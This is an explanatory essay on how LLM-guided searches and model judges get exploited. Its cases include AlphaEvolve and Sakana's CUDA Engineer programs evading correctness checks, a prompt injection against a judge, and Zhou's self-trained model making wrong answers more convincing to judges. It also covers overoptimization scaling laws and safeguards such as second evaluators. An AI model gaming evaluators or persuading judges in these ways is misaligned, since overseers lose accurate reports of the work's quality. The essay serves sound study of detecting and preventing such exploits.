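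An AlphaEvolve experiment may make thousands of model calls over several days, and a flaw found late can waste all of that work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes an interface that is meant to catch mistakes early. Users first test their program and evaluator locally and look at the scores and pictures of the results. A separate AI component, called a critique agent, scans the setup for known kinds of reward hacking. This scan seems worth doing, but it may well miss a loophole specific to a new problem.

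Fixing a public benchmark also makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Oved and colleagues therefore kept the official transaction evaluator after they found the fault. They left the programs that exploited it in their results and clearly disclosed this. Still, as long as researchers use the original code, a strategy that schedules every transaction will look worse than one that omits some.

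### Who notices

Faults in an evaluator are easier to notice when a proven limit shows which scores are impossible. In the triangle problem, a theorem gave the minimum area, so a smaller area was obviously wrong. In the overlap problem, the constant that AlphaEvolve was trying to increase had a proven upper limit of 0.411. Open problems often have much weaker limits, so a small exploit can look like the slight improvement on the record that researchers hope to see.

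An unexpected score can also come from a mistake by the researchers rather than a fault in the search or its scoring code. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew every pair of constants for which a certain inequality holds for all polynomials of a given kind. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all other pairs, but it couldn't rule out some of them. When they examined its polynomials, they realized they had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to sum to zero. Another mathematician later proved their revised inequalities.

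Reading the programs is the most direct way to tell a discovery from an exploit, but a single run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. In the interface described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the setup assistant therefore writes code that draws each candidate, so that users can judge its behaviour without reading the program. This suits packings and point sets, where an invalid shape may be visible at a glance. Drawings help less when the exploit is in the data passed to the evaluator. For example, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that programs gained high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. Python's special value "not a number" can cause a similar fault. Testing whether it is larger than another number always gives false, so code that rejects a packing only if its overlap is larger than zero will accept one whose overlap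 is "not a number".

Sometimes outsiders find the problem. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write code for graphics processors, had made some operations 10 to 100 times faster. People outside the company had good reason to test such a large claim, and they could do so because Sakana had published the code. They found that one of the supposedly faster programs was slower than the standard version. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the check for correct output.

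Standard precautions catch only some of these cases. Google Cloud recommends blocking certain Python commands, checking that the program hasn't changed code outside the section it may edit, running it twice to check that the output is the same, and keeping the scoring code where the model can't read it. It also suggests treating programs that finish in microseconds as suspicious and testing the winner on held-out data. The timing rule might flag a program that schedules a single transaction. Most of the other precautions would probably miss it, since it needs no forbidden commands and can give the same answer twice. Testing on held-out workloads wouldn't help, because the incomplete check would accept a partial schedule for those too. Hiding the scoring code makes a deliberate exploit harder to write, but the model can still produce one by accident.

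A second, separately written evaluator offers better protection. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues computed the total area with a geometry library and confirmed it with separate code that estimated the area by sampling points. Two such programs are unlikely to share a numerical bug, but they can easily omit the same requirement if the same person wrote both from the same description.

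The exploits that remain undetected are probably those that raise the score only modestly. AdaEvolve's score was so high that anyone would have wanted to see the program. OpenEvolve's best program beat EvoX's by about 13% because it left out about 45 transactions, but a gain of that size looks like ordinary progress.

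## Why selection can turn a judge's errors into winners

A programmer who finds a fault in an evaluator written as code can usually repair it with a few more lines. A model judge has no such line to repair, and nobody can list in advance everything that might mislead it. But a judge that makes mistakes can still be a useful guide, so an argument against judged fitness has to explain why selection would make the mistakes worse. It needs four premises:

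1. The judge overrates some of the candidates that the search can reach.
2. Its errors are systematic, so the same features mislead it again and again.
3. The search can find those features and pass them on to later candidates.
4. Selection continues after exploits have become cheaper than merit, meaning that misleading the judge takes fewer attempts than improving the work.

If all four premises hold, exploits will fill the top of the archive while the scores keep rising. There is a serious objection to each one. The amount of harm depends largely on whether the judge's errors are systematic, because purely random errors usually do far less.

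### Random noise

Suppose a search draws 100 candidates and each one's score is its merit plus an error. Merit and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 100 draws from this distribution averages about 2.51, so a perfect judge would pick a winner with an average merit of about 2.51. The noisy scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of them averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Because merit and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, on average half of the winning score, about 1.77, is merit and the other half is error.

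This judge is still worth using, since a candidate picked at random would have an average merit of 0. Noise of this kind makes selection less effective but does not make it favor worse candidates. Drawing more candidates keeps raising the winner's merit, which with about 3,000 candidates would reach the 2.51 that a perfect judge gets from 100. Rating each of the 100 candidates four times and averaging the ratings takes less computation, halves the typical error and raises the winner's merit to 2.24.

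*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a more general version. For each extra point of score, expected merit rises by Var(merit) / (Var(merit) + Var(error)), where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the example, this fraction is one half. If the error had four times the variance of merit, it would be one fifth. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always predicts higher merit. The proof assumes that merit is normally distributed and that error is either normally distributed or confined to a narrow range.

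### The optimizer's curse

The winner in the example scored 3.55 but should have scored 1.77. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this kind of disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that, even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, because the chosen option tends to be one that was overestimated. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it is too high by about 2, according to the online introduction *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

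The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that when the true values of three options are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of choosing the best is 73%. When they are 3 apart, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. Because of a faulty simulation, the original article gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for values 1 apart, so the curse fades more slowly with distance than that article suggested. An evolutionary search often ends with many close relatives of one candidate, which probably differ little in merit, so their ranking may be mostly luck.

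Picking the option with the highest estimate can still be the right decision, but *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains why it is a mistake to believe that estimate afterwards. If someone takes the better-looking option in each of a series of separate choices, the average of the winning estimates is systematically too high. Similarly, a team that ran a judged search on 50 research questions and reported the average rating of the 50 winners would overstate their quality. If the errors are random, replacing the winners' ratings with fresh ones removes this bias.

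Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves unreliable estimates further. This usually keeps the order the same if all the estimates are equally reliable, but can change the winner if they aren't. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, one with an accurate label of 50 and nine with labels that may be off by up to 19. The highest of the nine labels is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins, so someone who picks the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. A judge is probably less reliable on unusual ideas than on familiar ones, so a search that keeps the top scores may favour the ideas that the judge is worst at rating, even if the judge has no bias towards them.

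### Rare, large errors

Random errors do more damage when a few are very large. A distribution is called heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. When errors follow a bell curve, a very high score usually requires both high merit and good luck, but when they are heavy-tailed, it may come almost entirely from one huge error.

One example is a judge that scores merit exactly, except that it gives ten extra points to a random one in every 1,000 candidates. Merit again follows the standard bell curve. In a draw of 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets the bonus, and the winner's merit averages 2.27. In a draw of 1,000, someone probably gets it, and the average falls to about 1.4. In a draw of 10,000, about ten candidates get the bonus and the best of them wins with a merit of about 1.5, while the best candidate in the pool has 3.85. The larger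 draws produce worse winners on average than the draw of 100, even though each error is random.

If the judge gives the bonus independently in each rating, a second rating of the winner would expose the problem, because the same candidate would get the bonus twice only once in a million cases. If something in the candidate's text triggers the bonus, the second rating will repeat the mistake.

### Bias and exploitable error

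A stable bias is an error that the judge repeats whenever it rates the same candidate. It isn't always harmful. For example, adding one point to every score changes no rankings. If the judge adds a point only to papers with a formal proof, it will rank some papers too high, but its winner can be at most one point worse than the best candidate.

An exploitable error is a bias that depends on something the search can keep changing. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in a judge's training examples, the judge may have learned that longer is always better. A search can then lengthen its answers long after the extra text has stopped helping, which Gao and colleagues had seen happen in other experiments. The error has no obvious limit, because the search can always add more text.

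Combining several different judges works well if they make different mistakes, because one can catch what another misses, but different judges can still share systematic errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had three judges from different model families rate a model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems, without showing them the correct answers. The judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted about 24% of these answers, but all three accepted 44%. Requiring a unanimous vote therefore let through almost as many wrong answers as using the strictest judge alone.

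Zhou's explanation is that the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Adding judges then helps only with answers that look wrong to at least one of them. Zhou proves that under this model, if a search makes wrong answers more plausible, every voting rule tends to accept more of them, as long as an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

A better objection is that the fault may lie in how designers use the judge. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was rating, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. A prompt that merely told it to recompute the answer left the rate at 71.9%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its rate of wrong acceptances can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Making the judge answer first seems a strong remedy for problems with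 one definite answer, but it is harder to apply to novelty or publishability, where the judge has no answer to work out in advance.

### When sound candidates are rare

Even if a judge wrongly accepts only 5% of unsound candidates, the first premise may still hold, depending on what share of the candidates are sound.

Let p be the share of candidates that are sound, and let f be the share of unsound candidates that the judge accepts. These accepted but unsound candidates are false positives. Suppose for simplicity that the judge accepts all sound work. Out of N candidates, it then accepts pN sound ones and (1 − p)fN unsound ones. Its precision, the share of accepted candidates that are sound, is

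precision = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, with p = 1% and f = 5%. The judge accepts all 10 sound candidates and about 50 of the 990 unsound ones, so its precision is about 17%. With 100,000 candidates, it accepts 1,000 sound and 4,950 unsound ones, and its precision is the same. N cancels out of the formula, so drawing more candidates from the same source adds true and false claims in the same proportion.

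| Share of candidates that are sound | Precision if f = 5% | Precision if f = 1% | Precision if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

An evolutionary search changes the candidates it generates, so p and f both change as it runs. If the share of sound candidates, p, rises to 10% and f stays at 5%, precision rises from 17% to 69%. But if p only doubles to 2% while the unsound candidates become more convincing and f rises to 20%, precision falls to about 9%. A judged search can therefore produce more sound work in each round while errors make up a larger share of its winners.

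The objection to the first premise is strongest when most candidates are already sound. Zhou shows that the gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are correct can't be larger than the share that are wrong. In one test, where 84% of the model's answers were correct before training, the gap after training was only about 9 percentage points. Searches for discoveries rarely have such a high share of sound candidates, because they aim to find something better than what is already known, and most attempts fail.

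### Limits of resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives limit how much a model can gain by retrying until its answer passes a check, whatever the budget. Many researchers had hoped that retrying would let a weak model match a strong one. They let models retry programming tasks until their code passed the short tests in two standard benchmarks, then ran much longer hidden tests on the accepted code. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but cut off their decimals. The error passed the short tests because they contained only whole numbers.

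Weaker models passed the short tests with faulty code more often than stronger ones. For several weaker models, code that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. More attempts couldn't close the gap, because the rate of false positives stayed the same.

Further attempts can even lower precision. Stroebl and colleagues describe this mathematically, using values they measured for a small Llama model. On easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of attempts are correct. On hard tasks, only 13% are. The tests accept all correct code and 25% of wrong code. With these values, about 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. Precision falls because the Llama model has already finished most of the easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. Even with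 unlimited attempts, it would end up with correct code for only about 72% of the tasks.

The best number of attempts also depends on the penalty for a false positive. When that penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, all four models in one experiment did best with five attempts or fewer. If the penalty is high enough, it is better not to use a weak model at all.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* tested models that are now badly outdated, so its percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The underlying limit does not depend on the model, and *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) later found a similar pattern outside programming. The gap between automatic scores and human checks remained however many solutions the model drew, and false positives were more common on harder problems. Zhou's judge that commits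 to an answer first is consistent with this limit because it reduces f, which drawing more candidates leaves unchanged.

An evolutionary search can make false positives more common among new attempts, because attempts that the judge wrongly accepts go into later prompts. Resampling doesn't have this effect, since every attempt at the same task starts from the same prompt.

### How an exploit spreads

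Suppose that 1% of a population carries an exploit and that each carrier leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as a candidate without it. The ratio of carriers to other candidates starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.5 in each generation. Carriers make up 10% of the population after six generations, 47% after eleven and 57% after twelve.

The example assumes that every child inherits the exploit. But a language model rewrites parents freely, so an exploit that depends on the exact wording of one sentence will probably disappear. If at least a third of the carriers' children lose the exploit, carriers no longer have an advantage, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. The third premise therefore holds best for features that a model readily copies, such as length, a confident tone or a way of framing a claim.

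Twelve generations is also longer than many real lineages. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the winners were typically four to six steps from the starting program. After so few steps, an exploit with a 1.5-fold advantage would still be in a small minority of programs. However, selection is often much stronger. If programs with the exploit had five times as many offspring as other programs, they would be the majority after three generations. Islands can slow the spread, but FunSearch's restarts could carry an exploit from one island to another.

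The one-transaction schedule that Oved and colleagues found shows that an exploit can decide the result without becoming common. Heredity worsens the problem by giving the search many chances to improve an exploit once it appears.

### When exploits become cheaper than merit

Early candidates often have obvious faults, so improving the work is usually the easiest way to raise the score. If one attempt in 100 produces a real improvement and one in 5,000 produces an exploit that raises the score by the same amount, the search will mostly find real improvements. Later, when the easy improvements have run out and the next real improvement takes 50,000 attempts on average, the exploit will be ten times as likely to appear first. These numbers are invented, but AlphaEvolve's puzzle with the three guards followed a similar pattern.

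A search for research ideas may reach this point sooner, because a model can make a claim sound more important with one rewrite, while testing whether it is true may take a long experiment. But a field with many unexplored questions may offer real improvements for a long time, and a search that stopped early enough would never get to the exploits.

Gao and colleagues measured how the benefit of selection rises and then falls, using reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people to define the true quality of every answer. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used these as judges for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In both cases, true quality rose at first and later fell, while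 the judge's score kept rising.

They describe the curves with a distance d, which measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the model would normally write. (Formally, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) For best-of-n selection, the gain in true quality was close to

gain = d(α − βd),

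where α and β are constants that depend on the judge. The α term reflects how much selection helps at first, and the β term grows until it outweighs the benefit. The gain is largest at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Best-of-n selection covers this distance slowly, because d² grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gain peaked at 100 answers, it would not return to zero until about five million, according to the formula. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), and training can move the model much further from its starting point. Neither procedure is an evolutionary search, so the exact curves may not apply there.

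The fall in true quality supports the premise that judges' errors are systematic, because well-behaved noise could not have caused it. The researchers' theorem shows that with such noise, true quality would have kept rising with the score. They think quality fell mainly because selection produced answers unlike those the judges had trained on, and in these answers features such as length no longer indicated quality. Larger judges and more training data raised the peak. Using a larger model to write the answers barely changed the distance at which quality peaked, although a larger model might be expected to exploit the judge faster.

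Stopping at the peak in true quality would solve the problem, but a designer can't locate that peak from the judge's score. The researchers could see it in these experiments because they had the true quality of every answer. Without that information, a designer needs a held-out check on at least a sample of answers. The designer could also retrain the judge on fresh human ratings as the candidates change. Gao and colleagues calculate that this should delay the decline, under simplifying assumptions that they did not test.

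*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these findings to methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality, though another simple curve fitted about as well. Correcting for length, a known exploit, did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

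Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They treat selection as a choice among independent draws from a bell curve, guided by M comparisons, and prove that the gain can grow no faster than d or the square root of log M, whichever is smaller. Once d² passes roughly log M, moving further brings little benefit and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

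They then trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest true quality that selection with each judge could reach. This peak closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, even when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest judges, the data couldn't distinguish this rule from growth with log M itself, but under both rules the returns from more data diminish rapidly. If the peak were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. More human ratings can therefore make a judge safer to use for selection, but they won't make unlimited selection safe.

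Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a judge. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, but AlphaEvolve's prompt injection suggests that newer models can.

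## Experiments that optimize against a model judge

Gao and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth, so they could tell when a judge misled selection. A similar experiment on research ideas needs hypotheses that someone can check. Yang and Shi found such hypotheses in published tables of machine-learning results, and their study is probably the closest test so far of a search guided by a judge's opinion of novelty and quality. They pre-registered it, writing down their predictions and criteria before each stage. Some analyses they added after seeing the results deserve less weight.

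### A hypothesis that a table can check

Their main benchmark, NAS-Bench-201, is a table of results for 15,625 small neural networks that classify images. The networks differ only in six connections, or edges. Each edge carries one of five operations, such as a 3 × 3 convolution or "none", which removes the edge. The table gives every network's accuracy on three sets of images, so a program can look up the effect of any change.

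Each hypothesis claims that a change helps more, or less, in networks with a certain feature. For example, one hypothesis is that setting edge 2 to a 3 × 3 convolution helps less when edge 0 is "none". Edge 2 carries some other operation in 12,500 networks, and edge 0 is "none" in 2,500 of these. The program takes the average change in accuracy for those 2,500 networks and subtracts the average for the other 10,000. The differences are −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57 percentage points on the three sets of images. A hypothesis counts as true only if the difference has the predicted sign and is at least 2 points in size on all three sets, so this one narrowly fails on the first set.

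Networks of this kind allow 1,740 hypotheses, of which 198 (11%) are true. A second benchmark, HPOBench, covers the settings of another type of network and allows 296 hypotheses, of which 41 are true. Language models do much better than chance on both. Yang and Shi's baseline, which they call direct generation, was simply to ask the model for hypotheses. When they asked Claude Sonnet for ten about NAS-Bench-201, 79% were true on average.

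### Three searches with different fitness functions

Claude Opus, acting as the optimizer, could change a harness's roles, the number of hypotheses it drafted, the rule for choosing among them, and a strategy of up to 150 words. In each of three rounds, Opus proposed three harnesses. Each one ran six times, and the best replaced the current harness if it scored higher. Opus saw the scores of earlier harnesses and a sample of output from the current best, but not which hypotheses were true. The search made only nine proposals, compared with thousands in an AlphaEvolve run, so it had little opportunity to find a subtle exploit.

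Yang and Shi ran separate searches with three fitness functions. The first added the judge's ratings for novelty and quality, for a total between 2 and 20 for each set of ten hypotheses. The second counted true hypotheses. The third, verified surprise, counted hypotheses that were true and that a panel of other models had considered unlikely. The panel rated every possible hypothesis in advance, without access to the table.

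The search for high ratings produced a harness in which the model looks for gaps, proposes ideas and criticizes them in three separate roles. It drafts 20 hypotheses and keeps ten. Opus developed this harness using Sonnet's hypotheses about NAS-Bench-201. Yang and Shi then ran it unchanged with three generators on both benchmarks, 24 times in each case, and compared it with 24 runs of direct generation.

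| Benchmark | Generator | True hypotheses, direct | True hypotheses, judge-optimized | Judge's score, direct | Judge's score, judge-optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Sonnet | 79% | 43% | – | – |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Opus | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench | Claude Sonnet | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| HPOBench | Claude Opus | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
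| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

The share of true hypotheses fell by between 46% and 68%, while the judge's score rose in all five comparisons that included one. The judge rated the first pair of runs only later, and it also rated the judge-optimized ones higher. Yang and Shi had predicted both changes. The harness also did badly with generators and a benchmark that were not used to develop it, so overfitting to Sonnet or NAS-Bench-201 does not fully explain the problem.

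With GPT-6 Astra on HPOBench, the judge's total score rose by only 0.3 points, while the harness lost more than half of its true hypotheses. The damage was worst on a private table from another field, where only about 3% of possible hypotheses are true. There the judge's score rose from 6.63 to 8.75, while precision fell from 40% to 3%, no better than guessing. This test had only eight runs of each kind, and outsiders can't repeat it because the table is private.

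### Why the judge gave higher ratings to worse hypotheses

The strategy Opus wrote bans two kinds of hypothesis "because experts find them obvious". One kind concerns what the change replaces, such as the claim that a convolution helps more where there was no connection before. The other concerns conditions that leave the changed part of the network unused. Hypotheses of these two kinds are also true most often. On NAS-Bench-201, 27.5% of all possible hypotheses about what a change replaces are true, as are 17.3% of those in which the condition removes another edge, compared with 6.7% of the rest.

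With Sonnet, the rest grew from 3% of the hypotheses under direct generation to 74% under the judge-optimized harness. Hypotheses drawn at random in the direct-generation proportions would be true about 24% of the time, compared with about 10% in the harness's proportions. One could therefore argue that the harness did what a good research assistant should do, replacing obvious claims with harder ones, where anyone would make more mistakes.

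HPOBench allows a fairer comparison because direct generation also produced many of the harder hypotheses there, and 80% to 96% of those were true, depending on the generator. The judge-optimized harness produced only this type there, and its hypotheses were true less often, at 35% to 43%. The same comparison isn't possible on NAS-Bench-201 because direct generation produced only 14 of the harder hypotheses in 72 runs. On the one type that both methods often produced there, the harness was less accurate than direct generation with Sonnet and Opus and about as accurate with GPT-6 Astra.

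A likely reason is that the harness's instructions tell the model to explain why the opposite of each hypothesis is also plausible, and to prefer hypotheses that an informed expert might bet on or against. A model that follows these instructions will tend to discard the claims it has most reason to believe.

The judge had some ability to recognize truth. In 72 runs before any optimization, sets with more true hypotheses tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.53). But novelty ratings tended to be higher when the panel thought the hypotheses less likely to be true (a correlation of −0.58). Because the fitness function added the two ratings, the search could raise the total by increasing novelty at the expense of truth. GPT-6 Astra, used as a second judge on the same runs, gave the judge-optimized sets higher novelty ratings and lower quality ratings in all six comparisons.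 The two changes nearly cancelled out, so its total rose by at most 0.33.

Persuasive writing explains part of the first judge's preference. Each hypothesis came with a sentence explaining it, and when Yang and Shi removed these sentences, the judge still clearly preferred the judge-optimized sets in four of the six comparisons. The judge's scores for individual runs were also unreliable. When it rated the same runs twice, the two totals for each run agreed only weakly, and sometimes not at all, although the averages over 24 runs were similar. The optimizer had to choose between harnesses using only six runs of each.

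Harnesses that produce many false hypotheses were also easy to find. In the early 72-run screen, three of eight harnesses that no search had tuned lowered Sonnet's precision by 45 to 56 percentage points. The judge-led search could therefore arrive at such a harness simply by keeping one of the many bad variations, since the judge's score didn't penalize them.

### Is a surprising truth worth several errors?

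The judge-optimized harness usually produced fewer surprising truths as well as more errors. A scientist might reasonably prefer four surprising truths among ten ideas to eight truths that everyone expected, if testing takes few resources, so Yang and Shi's count of the hypotheses in each run that were true and that the panel had rated below 50% is also relevant. This number fell in four of the six comparisons. With Opus on NAS-Bench-201, it dropped from 6.96 under direct generation to 2.75 under the harness. It rose from 3.54 to 4.25 with Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201 and from 3.33 to 3.50 with GPT-6 Astra on HPOBench, but neither rise is good evidence of an improvement.

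### Searches that used the truth also went wrong

The search that counted true hypotheses had exact information about truth, but the count did not reward novelty, and the resulting harness proposed safe hypotheses. The panel rated them 6.2 percentage points more likely on average than those from direct generation. In eight fresh runs with Sonnet, the harness's precision was only about one percentage point higher than that of direct generation.

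The search for verified surprise failed at first, partly because of a programming error. A filter meant to reject harnesses that mentioned details of the benchmark blocked every word beginning with "conv", so it eliminated two of the first three proposals for containing the word "conventional". Yang and Shi fixed the filter and repeated the search, which accepted one of nine proposals, the harness that drafts 30 hypotheses and selects ten in a second call. This harness averaged 1.67 surprising truths per run during the search but only 1.25 in new runs, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

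The harness proved useful when they rescored it with a better measure, which they call excess truth. They first adjusted the panel's probabilities to match how often such hypotheses are true. A true hypothesis then earns one minus its adjusted probability, and a false one loses its adjusted probability. For example, a true hypothesis at 30% earns 0.7, and a false one at 97% loses 0.97. In new runs with Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, the harness scored 1.77 higher per run than direct generation, with a 90% interval from 1.30 to 2.25. The interval widened to between 0.38 and 3.30 after accounting for the same hypotheses recurring.

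The rule for selecting the ten is to keep hypotheses that the model rates at least 55% likely but expects other models to rate below 50%. When Yang and Shi told it to keep the ten most likely to be true instead, the gain disappeared. It isn't clear that the model followed the rule literally, because Sonnet, when asked separately, often rated the hypotheses it kept as unlikely. Avoiding the false hypothesis about edges 0 and 2, which the panel rated 97% likely, contributed most to the gain. That hypothesis missed the threshold for truth by only 0.07 points, so part of the gain depends on where they set the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 points, which makes this hypothesis true, the harness still gained 1.14.

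The original score for surprise had a more serious fault. Yang and Shi had asked the panel only how likely a change was to help more under the given condition, and subtracted the answer from 100 to get the probability that it would help less. This ignores the possibility that the condition makes no difference. If the panel gives 30% to "more", 10% to "less" and 60% to "no difference", the subtraction gives "less" a probability of 70%. As a result, the score never counted a true "less" hypothesis as surprising, although more than half of the true hypotheses were of this kind.

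This fault produced a false discovery in another part of the study, where models could look up the results of 100 experiments before writing hypotheses. Under the original score, the results seemed to help Opus find almost twice as many surprising truths on NAS-Bench-201, 2.12 per run instead of 1.08. Nearly all of the gain came from a larger number of "more" hypotheses. After an outside audit pointed to the problem, Yang and Shi asked the panel about all three possibilities, and Opus then scored lower with the results than without them. Pre-registration had not helped, because they had committed to the faulty score before collecting any data, and it passed three rounds of confirmation.

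A bad harness can score well even on excess truth. On NAS-Bench-201, the judge-optimized harness scored higher than direct generation with both Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra, because the panel doubted many of its false hypotheses, so they barely lowered its score. Yang and Shi therefore count a gain as an improvement only if precision is at least 80% of the baseline.

### What one harness can show

The evidence against the judge comes from one harness, produced by one run of the optimizer. It shows that optimizing for a judge's ratings can greatly reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens. Another run might have produced a harmless harness, and a fitness function that gave quality more weight might have done better. Opus was the judge, the optimizer and a member of the panel for the other generators, so any bias it had may have affected several parts of the experiment.

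The hypotheses are also much narrower than ordinary research ideas, since they all have the same form and can be checked by a table lookup. Both benchmarks are public, and the strongest models' advance ratings separated true hypotheses from false ones well, so the models may have partly memorized the tables. If they did, the 79% for direct generation would overstate how often they are right about questions whose answers are unknown. Nobody knows whether a judge would do better or worse as the fitness function for open-ended ideas, where it is harder to say what would make an idea true.

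### A model that trains on its own approval

The self-play experiments by Zhou use simpler questions but change the model itself. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered grade-school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made it more likely to give answers like those it had accepted and less likely to give answers like those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72% before training, but the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%.

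Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by turning off its reasoning and making it answer in a fixed format. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it can work them out. The setup is artificial, but it produced many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

Let a be the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers. Subtracting a gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

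gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Before training, a was 0.21, f was 0.65 and m was about 0.04, so the gap was about 0.79 × 0.65 − 0.21 × 0.04, or 0.51. Training left a almost unchanged but raised f to about 0.9, and the gap grew to 0.74. Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can never be larger than 1 − a, which was 0.79 here. This limit follows from arithmetic alone, but the experiment showed that training brought the gap close to it.

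To confirm that the judge was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for answers that matched the correct one. The judge's approval then barely changed, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. Such a small gain from a perfect reward suggests that the training was too brief to teach the model much mathematics, so it is not surprising that accuracy failed to improve under the judge. The more important result is that the wrong answers became more convincing. When the original, untrained judge rated answers to a sample of the problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers produced before training and 89% of those produced after. The later wrong answers were shorter and well structured, but their arithmetic was wrong.

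A Gemma judge that was not used in the training accepted 76% of the wrong answers before it and 92% after. Zhou also tried rewarding only answers that judges from three model families all accepted, but the training exploited this panel too. The share of wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge that was not used in the training also accepted more of them.

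The reward that avoided the problem used a judge that solved each question without seeing the model's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. Across three repetitions, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, even after the model had trained on its verdicts. The model's accuracy again stayed flat.

The method also depends on a judge that can solve the problems, as a programming test shows. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself. With only one program to choose from, its approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With 16, the gap was 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Making the judge write its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same instruction narrowed the gap from 38 points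 to 23 for an eight-billion-parameter judge.

The failure also varied randomly between runs. When Zhou repeated the self-play with a larger Gemma model, the judge's approval rose sharply in three of five runs. In the other two, neither its approval nor the share of wrong answers it accepted changed much. The effect was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, which started out as a much stricter judge of its own answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that Qwen3-4B mostly answered correctly, the gap never became positive.

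### When choosing by a judge's score helped

Selection by a judge can also produce steady gains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had small models write several answers to medical and scientific questions, and two larger models chose the best one. On average, the chosen answer scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when there were four to choose from, and 17.2 points higher when there were 40. Both judges' choices beat the single answer in all 32 combinations tested.

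The gain showed no sign of slowing down. Gao and colleagues use a distance d, where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n selection, so d is about 0.8 for four answers and 1.6 for 40. The distance doubled, and the gain slightly more than doubled. But choosing the best of 40 answers is still mild selection, and the decline that Gao and colleagues found might only appear with many more.

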